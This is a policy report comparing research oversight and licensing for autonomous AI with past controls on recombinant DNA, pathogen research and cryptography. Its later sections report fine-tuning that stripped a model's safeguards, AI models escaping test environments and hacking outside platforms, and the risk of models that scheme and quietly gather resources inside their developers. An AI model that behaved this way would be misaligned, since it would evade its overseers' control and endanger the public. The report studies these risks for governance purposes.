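# Research oversight and product licensing for autonomous AI: how these tools work and where they fall short

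## What research oversight and product licensing are, and why they may not fit autonomous AI

Research oversight and product licensing are two of the main tools governments use to control dangerous technologies. Research oversight means rules that require review, reporting or limits before or during research, such as a rule that a committee must approve an experiment on a dangerous virus. Product licensing prohibits anyone from selling or using a product, such as a new medicine, until an authority permits it. In approval regulation, a demanding form of licensing, the developer must run tests, and the regulator uses the results to decide whether to approve the product. The developer may present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use.

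Research oversight and product licensing are both forms of ex ante regulation, meaning rules that apply before harm occurs. Ex post regulation applies afterwards, chiefly through tort liability, which lets injured people sue for compensation. A court may require the victim to prove negligence, meaning that the defendant took too little care, or it may apply strict liability, under which the defendant must pay no matter how careful it was. Liability also affects behavior in advance, because a firm that expects to pay for accidents has a reason to prevent them.

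In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Shavell (1984) lists four considerations for choosing between liability and regulation: whether the authority or the private party knows more about the risk, whether the party could pay for all the harm, whether anyone would sue it, and what each system costs to run. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1984) explains why each approach falls short alone. Regulators know too little about risks to set the right precautions, and the threat of a lawsuit weakens when the injurer may escape suit or be unable to pay, so using both is generally better.

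Developers of advanced AI usually know more about their systems than any official does, which favors liability under this test. But the damages from a large enough disaster would exceed any company's assets, and a thief or a terrorist is unlikely to pay them. Both problems favor rules that apply before harm occurs.

### Models, agents and security risks

An AI model is a computer program that turns inputs such as text or images into outputs. Most current models are neural networks, which are made of many simple units joined by connections of varying strength, called weights. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights using many examples until the outputs improve. Programmers never write out the resulting abilities as instructions. Developers measure the effort in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. A law may set a compute threshold, above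 which legal duties apply. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of US dollars, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

Copying is far cheaper. The weights are enough to run a copy of the model, and they fit in a file. In *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, the law professors Arbel, Tokson and Lin give the example of Meta's Llama 2, an open-weight model, which means anyone can download, run and alter its weights. The file is about 140 gigabytes, and a consumer connection can download it in a little over an hour.

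People usually alter a model by fine-tuning it, which means training it further to change its behavior. This can also be cheap. In an experiment that Arbel and colleagues recount, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology spent roughly $200 on fine-tuning to strip the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The altered model then answered a request for help obtaining a pandemic virus, which the original had refused. Another shortcut is distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. It can spread abilities even from models whose weights the developer keeps private.

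A model alone only returns outputs. To make it act, developers add scaffolding, which is software that gives the model tools, memory or the ability to work in many steps. The result is an AI agent, which can browse the web, write and run code, or hand tasks to other agents with little human supervision. "Autonomous AI system" is a broader term for any AI system that carries out tasks without step-by-step human direction, including physical machines such as self-driving cars. A frontier model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest capability of its time. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) also defines frontier AI by capability and sets no fixed threshold of size or training compute, so the boundary moves as the technology improves. Developers also use new models inside the company, often before release. This is called internal deployment,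 and it involves no sale to a customer.

Security risk covers deliberate misuse, theft of a system, and loss of human control over it. In misuse, a person uses a working system to cause harm, for instance through a cyberattack. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without its developer's safeguards. Loss of control, as Bengio and colleagues define it, means that AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Unlike ordinary product defects, such as a faulty airbag, misuse and theft involve an adversary, and a system that has escaped control may keep acting after its developer has noticed the problem.

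### Scherer's case against the usual tools

Matthew Scherer argued in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2016) that product licensing, research oversight and tort liability all seem badly suited to intelligent, autonomous machines. Scherer was a practicing attorney, and he drew his examples from the AI of the day, including chess programs, automated trading and early driverless cars. John Danaher, a legal scholar writing for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), divides Scherer's case into three arguments, about defining AI, about rules applied before harm occurs (ex ante) and about rules applied afterward (ex post). Together they raise eight problems: the difficulty of defining AI, unforeseeable behavior, two forms of lost control, and four features of AI research that make it hard to regulate.

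The weakest argument is that AI is too hard to define. A regulator needs to know what the rules cover, and experts do not agree on what AI is. Scherer points out that if AI means any machine that pursues a goal, a simple stamping machine might qualify. If it means a machine that acts rationally, the definition includes harmless chess programs and excludes erratic systems that could be more dangerous. Danaher replies that governments already regulate energy, medicine and transport, which are also vague categories. A legislature can write a broad definition and let the regulator decide which systems deserve attention. Scherer himself says that imprecise terms are hardly unique to AI.

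The major man-made dangers of the twentieth century, such as nuclear technology, industrial pollution and mass-produced goods, required expensive plants. Outside government, only large corporations could afford these plants, and the people who ran them had to be there in person. Regulators therefore had little trouble finding out who was creating a risk and where. Scherer argues that AI research can escape their notice because it may be discreet, diffuse, discrete and opaque.

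*Discreet* means the work needs little visible infrastructure. Anyone with a reasonably modern computer and an internet connection can contribute to an AI project from a garage, a dorm room or a train station lobby.

*Diffuse* means that the people working on a project may be far apart and may not belong to the same organization. Scherer's example is scikit-learn, a free library of machine-learning code that volunteers improve over the internet. On one day in April 2015, nine users made nineteen changes to it. According to their profiles, two were in Switzerland, two in France, one in the United States and one in India, while some gave no location.

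*Discrete*, as distinct from *discreet*, means that different people can design the components of an AI system at different times and places without coordinating. Someone who contributes to a free software library often cannot know who will use it later, and developers buy ready-made commercial hardware and software because that is cheaper than building their own. A hazard may arise only when somebody puts the components together.

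*Opaque* means that outsiders may not be able to find out how the system works. Scherer contrasts this with a car, which has about 30,000 parts that interact in ways its designers, suppliers and ordinary mechanics all understand. The code in a software component bought from another company is often secret, and both the customer and the companies that build the component into their products may miss a defect.

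These features would hamper both tools, because research oversight needs a project to review and licensing needs an applicant. If the participants live in several countries and have no contract with one another, one country's rules reach only some of them. Regulators can easily find a large firm, but Scherer expected many firms to move their AI work abroad if the rules at home became too intrusive.

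Strangers in several countries can improve a code library, but that does not mean they can build a system dangerous enough to need a license. A regulator could ignore the library's contributors and deal with whoever assembles and runs the finished system. Scherer concedes some of this. He thinks the law already has remedies for discreteness and opacity, since courts have long divided blame among the makers of car parts and a law could require companies to publish their code. He is more troubled that the work is discreet and diffuse.

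Scherer later became less worried about opacity, one of the four problems. In a 2018 talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, he said that physicians used the smallpox vaccine before anyone knew what a virus was, and that the makers of some psychiatric drugs still do not fully understand how they work. Society manages such products through rigorous testing, he said, though he immediately added that he did not want a drug-style regulator for AI. Danaher, by contrast, ranks opacity and diffuseness as the most serious of the four. They disagree about how well testing can substitute for understanding. A clinical trial can show that a drug is safe enough without explaining why, but the same reasoning applies to AI only if a system's behavior in tests is a good guide to its behavior in use.

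### Why autonomy weakens rules that act after harm

If regulators cannot find the work in advance, they might wait until it causes harm and let the courts decide who pays. Scherer argues that autonomy makes this harder too.

Courts hesitate to hold people liable for harm they could not have foreseen, and developers often want AI to produce results that no human would have expected. Scherer's example is C-Path, a program for studying cancer tissue. Pathologists had suspected that the supportive tissue around a tumor might help predict the course of the disease, but C-Path found that for breast cancer this tissue was a better guide than the cancer cells themselves, contrary to prevailing medical opinion. A system that continues to learn after sale could also produce unexpected results that cause harm. A court might treat what happened to the system after the sale as a superseding cause, an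 intervening event that frees the designer from liability, and victims could then go without compensation.

Danaher does not think this is especially serious, because the law can respond with strict liability, or with vicarious liability, which holds one party liable for the acts of another. That seems right about compensation, but liability helps less with security risk, where the greater worry is that the harm will be too large to compensate or impossible to reverse.

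Scherer distinguishes a loss of local control, in which the people legally responsible for a system can no longer control it, from a loss of general control, in which no human can. (Danaher calls the second kind "global".) If a model were stolen, the loss would be local, because the thief could still control it. The causes may be mundane, such as a corrupted file, a security breach or the speed of computers. In the "flash crash" of 2010, interactions between automated trading programs quickly caused a massive economic disturbance. Scherer is most interested in losses of control caused by design choices with unintended consequences. He borrows an example from a standard textbook, in which a machine with the goal of minimizing human suffering determines that the surest method is to eliminate humans.

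Scherer notes that even a general loss of control need not be dangerous if the system's objectives match the public's. But nobody knows how to guarantee such a match, and a lawsuit cannot restore control once it is lost. He therefore concludes that if catastrophic scenarios are realistic, action beforehand would be necessary. The difficulty of controlling finished systems also does not make their development harder to regulate. His argument about the nature of AI research counts against ex ante rules, while his argument about autonomy counts against relying on ex post rules. The more severe the possible harm, the stronger the reason to attempt ex ante rules despite the obstacles. Arbel and colleagues follow the argument about autonomy. They too find existing legal doctrine ill-equipped for highly capable AI, and they want oversight of the technology itself, from the research stage onward.

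### Large firms and voluntary certification

Scherer qualified his argument by noting that although one person with a laptop can do AI research, such people will not necessarily make the important advances. Google had paid $500 million for the British company DeepMind in 2014, and other large technology firms were investing heavily. If computing power proved crucial, he wrote, governments and large corporations might be the only ones able to build powerful systems for many years. Regulators would then know where to look, much as they did with nuclear plants. By 2018 Scherer saw AI development both concentrating in large companies and spreading among scattered developers. He said governments could conceivably enlarge their existing agencies to deal with giant companies, but it was hard to see how this would help with the scattered developers.

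He proposes an Artificial Intelligence Development Act, under which a new agency would certify AI systems as safe. Certification would be voluntary, and unapproved products would not be banned. An applicant would test its system under the agency's rules and hand over the results and the complete source code, and the agency would then run its own tests. Preliminary testing would have to take place in a closed environment. The rules might, for example, forbid tests on networked computers or on robots that can manipulate physical objects.

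Companies would have an incentive to apply for certification because it would reduce their liability. Someone harmed by a certified system would have to prove negligence. Liability for an uncertified system would be strict, and also joint and several, so the victim could recover the full amount from any company that helped develop, sell or operate it. A public fund would pay successful claims over certified systems when the responsible companies were insolvent. Courts would decide whether the system that caused the harm still matched the certified version, and anyone who had modified it beyond that version would lose the protection.

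This kind of trade has an economic rationale. In *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013) argue that unpredictable court judgments discourage useful activity, and that society can gain when complying with safety standards reduces or removes a firm's liability.

The scheme is much better suited to companies with products and assets than to the worst security risks. In a second essay for the IEET, Danaher objects that it does little to find scattered developers, who may have no consumer product planned and so little reason to seek certification. He also asks how officials could certify a system as safe if even its designers cannot anticipate what it will do. Greg Scopino, a lawyer at the US Commodity Futures Trading Commission who replied to Scherer in Atlanta, raised practical doubts. When the commission proposed a repository for the source code of trading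 programs, the industry objected fiercely. Firms feared losing trade secrets because an official who examined their code might soon work for a competitor, and because hackers had already broken into federal systems. A regulator that collects the code of powerful AI systems could also become a target for theft.

Scherer meant his proposal to start a discussion, and he conceded that AI might need mandatory approval, as drugs do, if it poses a catastrophic risk.

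### The facts that would settle the dispute

Much of this dispute is about facts, and several of them have changed or become easier to check since 2016. One is whether building a dangerous AI system requires resources that an authority can see, such as large data centers, and how long that stays true once others can copy, fine-tune or distill the system. Scherer's pessimism about ex ante rules and his hope that large firms will make the problem manageable both depend heavily on the answer.

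Tests before release may not reveal what an autonomous system will do after users give it new tools or other developers alter it. A license based on those tests may then certify a system that no longer exists in the same form. A license to sell also does nothing about theft or loss of control during internal deployment, so the case for research oversight depends on how much of the danger arises before there is a product.

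Scherer's historical contrast also needs checking, because he chose technologies with large plants and visible owners, while governments have tried to oversee research that needed neither. For example, biologists can do risky work in an ordinary laboratory, and a mathematician can devise a new cipher at a desk.

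## How research oversight worked for biology and cryptography

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the combined DNA, called recombinant DNA, inside ordinary laboratory bacteria. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to modify *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, with DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents. Other scientists asked what would happen if the bacteria escaped, and Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking researchers everywhere to put off the riskiest kinds of recombinant DNA work until they knew more about the hazards.

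### Asilomar and the NIH Guidelines

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference center on the California coast, to decide how recombinant DNA research could resume. They agreed that most experiments could go ahead if laboratories matched their precautions to the estimated risk, but that a few should not be done yet. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of biomedical research, turned this agreement into detailed guidelines in June 1976.

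The basic procedure has changed little. A scientist registers a project with the institution's biosafety committee, which has at least five members, including two with no other connection to the institution. The registration form describes where the DNA comes from, what it does, which organism will receive it and how the laboratory will contain that organism. Containment can be physical, such as a sealed room, or biological, such as a weakened strain of bacteria that dies outside the laboratory.

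Much routine work is exempt. Scientists can start other low-risk experiments as soon as they submit the form, but riskier ones must wait for the committee, which may refuse or require stricter containment. A few also need NIH's approval, such as those that would make a microbe resistant to a drug doctors rely on to control it. The 1976 version went further and banned six kinds of experiment, including any release of recombinant organisms into the environment.

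NIH makes compliance with the Guidelines a condition of its grants, though it cannot fine or jail a scientist who ignores them. The condition covers recombinant DNA work across the whole institution, whoever pays for it, so one careless laboratory can endanger a university's other funding. According to NIH (2026), institutions must report significant violations, accidents and illnesses within thirty days, and some exposures immediately. In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without the university's approval. He lost federal grants and his post as head of a department.

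Companies without NIH money did not have to follow the Guidelines. Congress considered bills to cover these companies in the late 1970s but passed none. Cambridge, Massachusetts, wrote the Guidelines into a city ordinance in 1977, so private laboratories there had to comply too.

Nobody has documented a public health disaster from the kinds of experiments that worried the scientists at Asilomar. Supporters of the precautions credit them for this, while skeptics think there was little danger anyway. In the late 1970s Wallace Rowe and Malcolm Martin of NIH tested the danger by giving mice bacteria that carried the DNA of a mouse virus. The mice almost never became infected, and NIH continued to relax the Guidelines. The results support the skeptics' view for most of the work, although the scientists who called for a pause in 1974 had no such evidence.

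### Controlling the organisms

The organizers of Asilomar focused on accidents and left biological weapons off the agenda. In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a microbiologist with ties to a white supremacist group, bought plague bacteria by mail from a commercial supplier. Owning the bacteria was legal, so prosecutors had to charge him with fraud in placing the order. The next year, Congress called for controls on shipments. In 2001 mailed letters containing anthrax killed five people, and Congress then extended the controls to possession.

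The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the Department of Agriculture run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program, which covers a list of several dozen dangerous organisms and toxins. A laboratory that wants to hold one must register, accept inspections and name an official responsible for compliance. The FBI checks everyone who will have access, and the program must approve each transfer in advance. Unregistered possession is a crime, so the rules apply to private companies as much as to universities.

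Vetting did not solve the problem of insiders. The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who had worked with anthrax for years. Ivins died before any trial, and a National Academies panel later found that the genetic evidence alone could not prove where the spores came from. Registered laboratories also make mistakes. In 2015 a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a shipment from an Army laboratory in Utah, where staff believed they had killed the spores. Investigators learned that the Army had been sending out live spores for about a decade.

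Inspectors also visit only the laboratories they know about. In 2022, a city code officer in Reedley, California, noticed a garden hose coming out of a supposedly empty warehouse. The warehouse housed a private laboratory that had never registered with the program, and it held containers labeled with the names of dangerous pathogens.

### Dual-use research after the H5N1 papers

In 2011 two NIH-funded teams altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from one person to another. Biologists call such work dual-use research because the results might help health officials recognize a dangerous strain in the wild but might also help someone make one.

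No federal policy had required anyone to consider misuse before the experiments began. In December 2011 a government advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details. The board reversed itself the following March, and both papers appeared in full. The Dutch government required an export license for Fouchier's manuscript, which he obtained under protest. By then the results existed and reviewers had copies, so officials could only argue about how widely the results should spread.

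The US government responded in March 2012 by telling funding agencies to review research on 15 agents and toxins if the work might have any of seven effects, such as making a vaccine ineffective. A 2014 policy made universities responsible for some of the reviewing. From 2014 to 2017, the government paused funding for some gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. When it ended the pause, it added a special review for work likely to create a potential pandemic pathogen. Only a handful of projects went through that review in its first years.

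The limits of this oversight became obvious in 2022, when scientists at Boston University put the spike protein of the Omicron variant onto an early strain of the virus that causes COVID-19. NIH rebuked the university for not seeking permission, and the university replied that it had paid for the experiment itself. Genetic Literacy Project's *COVID research transparency* (2022) recounts that the altered virus was less lethal to mice than the early strain. But it was more lethal than Omicron, so whether the scientists had made a virus more dangerous depended on which parent strain was the baseline.

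In May 2024 the White House combined the various reviews under new rules. The rules would cover more experiments than before, but fewer than officials had proposed a year earlier, according to Science's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024). Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who had long wanted tighter control, gave them an A minus. His main complaint, in an interview with Zimmer and Mueller (2024), was that the public would learn little about the research under review.

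### The 2025 order and the 2026 funding ban

Those rules were due to take effect on May 6, 2025. The day before, President Donald Trump signed *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), an order to replace them. The order required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" and gave them 120 days to write a new policy. It also gave officials 180 days to find a way to control research done without federal money, and to draft a law if they lacked the power to control it.

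Two days later, NIH stopped accepting applications for such work, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. On June 18 it gave institutions until the end of the month to search their entire portfolios and report any project that fitted the definition (Elliott, 2025). In September, Reason (2025) reported that the deadlines for the permanent policy had passed with nothing issued, and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses.

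The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* appeared on July 20, 2026, more than ten months late. Earlier policies had mostly sent dangerous proposals to reviewers, but this one bars federal funding for research with biological agents if the research has a substantial risk of producing any of seven outcomes and "could result in significant negative societal consequences." The outcomes include making the agent more harmful or easier to spread, weakening a vaccine against it, and recreating an extinct pathogen. The policy drops the earlier lists of named organisms, so scientists have to judge the likely result of their research.

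Before applying for money, the lead scientist must state in writing whether the project meets or might meet the definition. If so, a panel of at least five experts at the institution weighs the risks and benefits and helps prepare a plan to keep the work within the rules. A single federal review body then advises the funding agency, within 90 days where practicable. It may also audit up to a quarter of the statements in which scientists say the rules do not apply to their work. A scientist whose work unexpectedly meets the definition must stop at once and tell the funding agency within 24 hours. Violators can lose their grants and be barred from receiving federal life-science funds for up to five years.

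The federal body is formally responsible for confirming that a project is not dangerous gain-of-function research. However, according to a footnote, reviewers should weigh any contribution to medical countermeasures against the possible harm. They therefore still judge whether a risky experiment is worth doing, but now as part of deciding whether it meets the definition.

This is one reason people disagree so much about the policy's effects. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* quotes Lipsitch, who thinks agencies could apply it in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive." Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, believes the policy's writers meant to chill infectious disease research in general. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal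 of the American Society for Microbiology said the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

The critics can already point to delayed research. Work that NIH flagged in 2025 was still on hold in mid-November 2026 while the agency prepared its own requirements, according to *Immediate*, Harvard Medical School's list of policy changes for researchers. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 虎嗅网, puts the number of paused projects at 40. About half concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The policy's timetable is unclear because one passage gives agencies 120 days to issue guidance and another gives them 180.

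In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), the agency's director described the policy as the first explicit prohibition of dangerous gain-of-function research, but the prohibition covers only federal funding. Institutions that take federal life-science money must also look for such research on their own premises and report it each year when someone else funds it. The government only "strongly encourages" everyone else to set up similar reviews. Stopping all such work would take a new law, according to the policy, which leaves the question to a working group. The policy also exempts purely computational research, including the design of new biological agents, unless it involves a foreign entity of concern. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the design in a laboratory.

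NIH has proposed using the same grant condition to oversee more research. The draft policy in its *Request for Comment* (2026) would replace the 1976 Guidelines and cover all biohazards, including unmodified natural pathogens. It would apply to all laboratory work with biohazards at any institution that receives NIH funding, including projects NIH does not fund. The comment period closed in October, and NIH had not adopted the draft by mid-November.

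### Ordering a pathogen's DNA

A list of controlled organisms works best when people can get those organisms only from someone who already has them. In 2002 scientists built poliovirus from chemicals, which showed that a virus could be made without an existing sample. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces how DNA suppliers then began to check orders voluntarily. In 2017 a Canadian team funded by a drug company announced that it had rebuilt horsepox, a relative of smallpox, from DNA it had bought by mail.

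On November 5, 2026, the US government required federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA from suppliers that verify customers and check orders for dangerous sequences. According to Harvard Medical School, the deadline at NIH is July 2027 for DNA and October 2027 for benchtop machines that make it. Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), called the policy a welcome start but pointed out that suppliers need not check pieces shorter than 50 base pairs, the units of DNA length. He fears that a terrorist could order many short pieces from different companies and join them (王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*). Gronvall added that the rule does not cover machines already in laboratories.

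The U.S. DNA screening policy also doesn't cover buyers without federal money, and NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* calls on Congress to include them. Screening DNA orders may still be easier to extend than research review, because a few companies supply many laboratories. Esvelt hopes suppliers will find it simplest to screen all their customers.

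### Reviewing cryptography before publication

Cryptography, the study of secret codes, involves no pathogens and little equipment. Until the 1970s, most serious work on it took place inside governments. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two people who had never met to agree on a secret key over a line that others could tap. Academic interest grew quickly, which worried the National Security Agency (NSA), the US agency that breaks foreign codes. If foreign governments learned from American journals how to make better codes, the agency could read less of their traffic.

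Officials first tried to control cryptography research with the powers they already had. In 1978 the government imposed a secrecy order on a cipher device that George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, had tried to patent, and lifted it after protests. In 1980 the National Science Foundation told the mathematician Leonard Adleman that it would not pay for part of his project because the NSA wanted to fund it instead. Adleman refused NSA money because he feared the agency would control the results, and the foundation relented.

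The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then asked academics to help find a compromise. In 1981 a study group of the American Council on Education recommended that authors voluntarily send the NSA their papers before publication. The agency could ask them to change or withhold material. An author who objected could appeal to an advisory committee, but was free to publish even if the committee sided with the NSA. Davida, who sat on the study group, dissented and argued that even voluntary restraint would damage the field.

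Many authors cooperated, and the NSA objected to few papers. But it had little control when it did object. In 1989 it asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a Xerox researcher, on fast encryption software. Copies had already gone to outside reviewers, and one reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

### Export licenses and the Bernstein case

The government had more power over products. It classed encryption software as a munition, so exporting it required a license from the State Department, which consulted the NSA. Putting the software on the internet could count as exporting it.

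Companies could easily get permission to export software with short keys, typically 40 bits long. A 40-bit key has 2⁴⁰ possible values, or about 1.1 trillion. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, found one such key in eight days by trying possible values on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers. Each extra bit doubles the work. Finding a 128-bit key, which Netscape already offered to American users of its web browser, would have taken 2⁸⁸ (about 3 × 10²⁶) times as long.

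The export controls kept strong encryption out of many mass-market products for most of the 1990s, and the NSA presumably read more foreign messages as a result, though how many more is secret. But people who wanted strong encryption could still get it. In 1991 the programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free encryption program that soon spread abroad, and prosecutors investigated him for three years without bringing charges. The rules did not cover printed books, so PGP's supporters later published its code on paper, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers. By 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States.

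The policy also did lasting damage. Some websites and browsers still supported the weak export versions long after they had any reason to, and in 2015 researchers showed that an attacker could trick them into using one.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote a short encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he needed a license to publish the code and a paper explaining it. Officials said he did. He sued in 1995, arguing that the rules forced scientists to get government permission to speak.

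Judge Marilyn Hall Patel agreed in 1996 that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is speech. She later found the licensing rules unconstitutional. A panel of the federal appeals court in San Francisco upheld the ruling in May 1999 by two votes to one. The majority objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for deciding appeals, and that applicants could not challenge a refusal in court. These objections concerned how the government ran the licensing system, and better procedures might have answered some of them.

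In September 1999 the appeals court withdrew the panel's opinion so that a larger group of judges could hear the case. Before they did, the government relaxed the rules. From January 2000 companies could export most retail encryption products of any key length after a single technical review, and programmers could post public source code if they notified the government. The judges sent the case back to Patel, who dismissed it in 2003 after officials said they would not enforce the remaining rules against Bernstein's work. Bernstein's case therefore produced no binding appeals ruling, although another federal appeals court held in 2000, in a suit by the law professor Peter Junger, that the First Amendment protects source code.

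Export law still reflects the change. It generally doesn't cover software that anyone may obtain and pass on, according to LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a study of the US government's powers over AI. A company that sends unpublished software abroad may still need a license.

### Why biologists accepted more control

Both fields were small when oversight began. Berg and the other signers of the 1974 letter knew most of the people who could do the experiments, and the leading cryptographers of 1981 would have fit in one lecture hall. But the biologists were afraid of their own experiments, and laboratory workers would have been among the first to fall ill. Few cryptographers thought their papers would hurt anybody. They also had reason to distrust the NSA as a reviewer, since it wanted to keep reading messages that better codes would protect.

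Oversight also depended on funding. University biologists relied on NIH grants, and NIH could make demands of their whole institution. Adleman could turn down NSA funding, and by the 1990s software companies and hobbyists were writing encryption programs without any grant to lose. Oversight of biology has the same weakness where research is privately funded, as the horsepox work and the Reedley laboratory showed.

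The clearest difference between the two fields is that biology depends on physical materials. Officials can lock up a plague culture, count the vials and prosecute someone who has one without permission. They could do nothing comparable with the encryption program PGP once copies were abroad. Officials are losing some of this control over biology as DNA synthesis improves, because a pathogen's sequence is information that people can copy as easily as a program. The government has responded with checks on purchases of DNA, a physical product that most laboratories still buy from a supplier.

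The effect of oversight is hard to measure in either field because there was no controlled test. Nobody can count the attacks that the Select Agent Program deterred, and the NSA has not published what it gained from a decade of weak encryption exports. The failures are easier to see, and in both fields many of them involved people the rules did not cover. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) counts biological agents among the closest comparisons for advanced AI because harm from either could spread fast and be hard to reverse. The comparison is weaker on funding, since most frontier AI research is paid for by private companies that don't depend on NIH grants.

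## Overseeing AI research inside companies

AI companies sometimes use a new model for a long time before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues, so research on the model overlaps with its use. An outside reviewer could step in at several points between the first experiments and the release, with different information at each.

### From experiment to internal use

Development starts with small experiments. Researchers change the training data, the network design or the training method, then train a small model to check whether the change helps. Large companies run so many of these experiments that a committee could not read a proposal for each one. A small model also gives only a rough idea of what the same change will do to a large one.

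The next stage is pretraining, in which a large model learns general patterns from huge amounts of text and other data. This stage would be the easiest for a reviewer to find. Haydn Belfield (2024) notes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that only a few companies can carry out frontier training runs, once or twice a year. Each run takes months and a large fraction of the company's computing power. The company plans it well in advance, so a reviewer could ask beforehand how it will protect the weights and which tests it will run. But nobody can test the model before it exists, and developers often learn what it can do only after training it.

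After pretraining, developers train the model further. Much of this training is reinforcement learning, in which software rewards the model for successful attempts, such as code that passes a test. Models acquire many of their skills as agents this way, and a company can repeat this stage several times with the same pretrained model. A rule that applied only before pretraining would not cover these later gains.

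Once employees start using the model, a reviewer can examine a working system and the tools and permissions the company has given it. Stix and colleagues propose a check just before this point. A team inside the company would test the model, and a separate board would decide which employees, if any, could use it and for what. The company would normally appoint the board, so it might replace or disband a board that refused too often. Their proposal would also allow a team from a government agency to do the board's job.

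### Why the rules for biology are hard to copy

NIH has influence over universities because it gives them grants. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, does not need such grants, since it raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A government would need to offer or withhold something else. Belfield suggests letting companies acquire large numbers of advanced AI chips only if they accept oversight. Stix and colleagues think companies might share information in return for electricity, land, faster permits or help with security.

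Pathogen inspectors have also had a list of dangerous organisms to work from, whereas AI researchers work with text, code and computer chips, which all have many harmless uses. Model weights are the closest thing to a pathogen culture, since a company can lock them up and limit who handles them. But officials cannot list a model before it exists, and the same model may help with both chemistry homework and a weapon. Some laws use a compute threshold as a rough substitute for a list.

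Dangerous experiments are hard to tell from protective ones. Testers who want to know whether a model can break into a computer network have to push it to try, and they may train it further so that it tries harder. Other researchers train a model to deceive people to check whether their monitoring catches it. Safety research can also make models more useful. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers, and further training steers it toward the kind they prefer. Researchers developed the method partly to make AI systems follow human wishes, and it helped companies turn text predictors into popular chatbots.

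Most research that makes models more dangerous is not about weapons or hacking. A method that helps a model learn more from the same data will probably improve it at many tasks, including harmful ones. A biosafety committee can ask whether an experiment might make a virus spread more easily, but asking whether an AI experiment might make a model more capable would flag much of a company's work.

### Why a check at release comes late

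A thief can steal the weights of a model as soon as they exist, which may be long before a regulator decides whether to allow its release. Belfield cites a five-level security scale from RAND, a research organization. In September 2024 no AI company had reached the third level, at which its defenses would probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Keeping out a foreign government would require the fourth or fifth level. More than two years later, Anthropic still gave protecting its weights as a main reason for delaying a training run.

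Tests can also go wrong. AI models have broken out of the closed environments where developers were testing them and hacked outside platforms, including Hugging Face, a website where developers share models (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*).

Companies use their models to build the next ones. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that AI now does most of the programming at the leading companies, though four years earlier it could hardly write a line of code that made sense. A model doing this work may have access to the company's code and computers. Stix and colleagues worry about scheming, in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. A scheming model could gain access to more and more resources while employees believed it was only doing research.

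*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing about 15 employees at Anthropic to estimate how much AI was speeding up research there. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. The twofold estimate is uncertain, because different ways of analyzing the benchmarks gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace, and including other companies' models lowered the estimate to 1.4.

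Some researchers doubt that much will come of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves. Scientific American quotes Mark Riedl, a professor at the Georgia Institute of Technology, accusing the big companies of joining a "hype train" about it. If Riedl is right, overseeing research inside companies is less urgent, but a thief could still steal a model's weights before release, and a model could still escape during a test.

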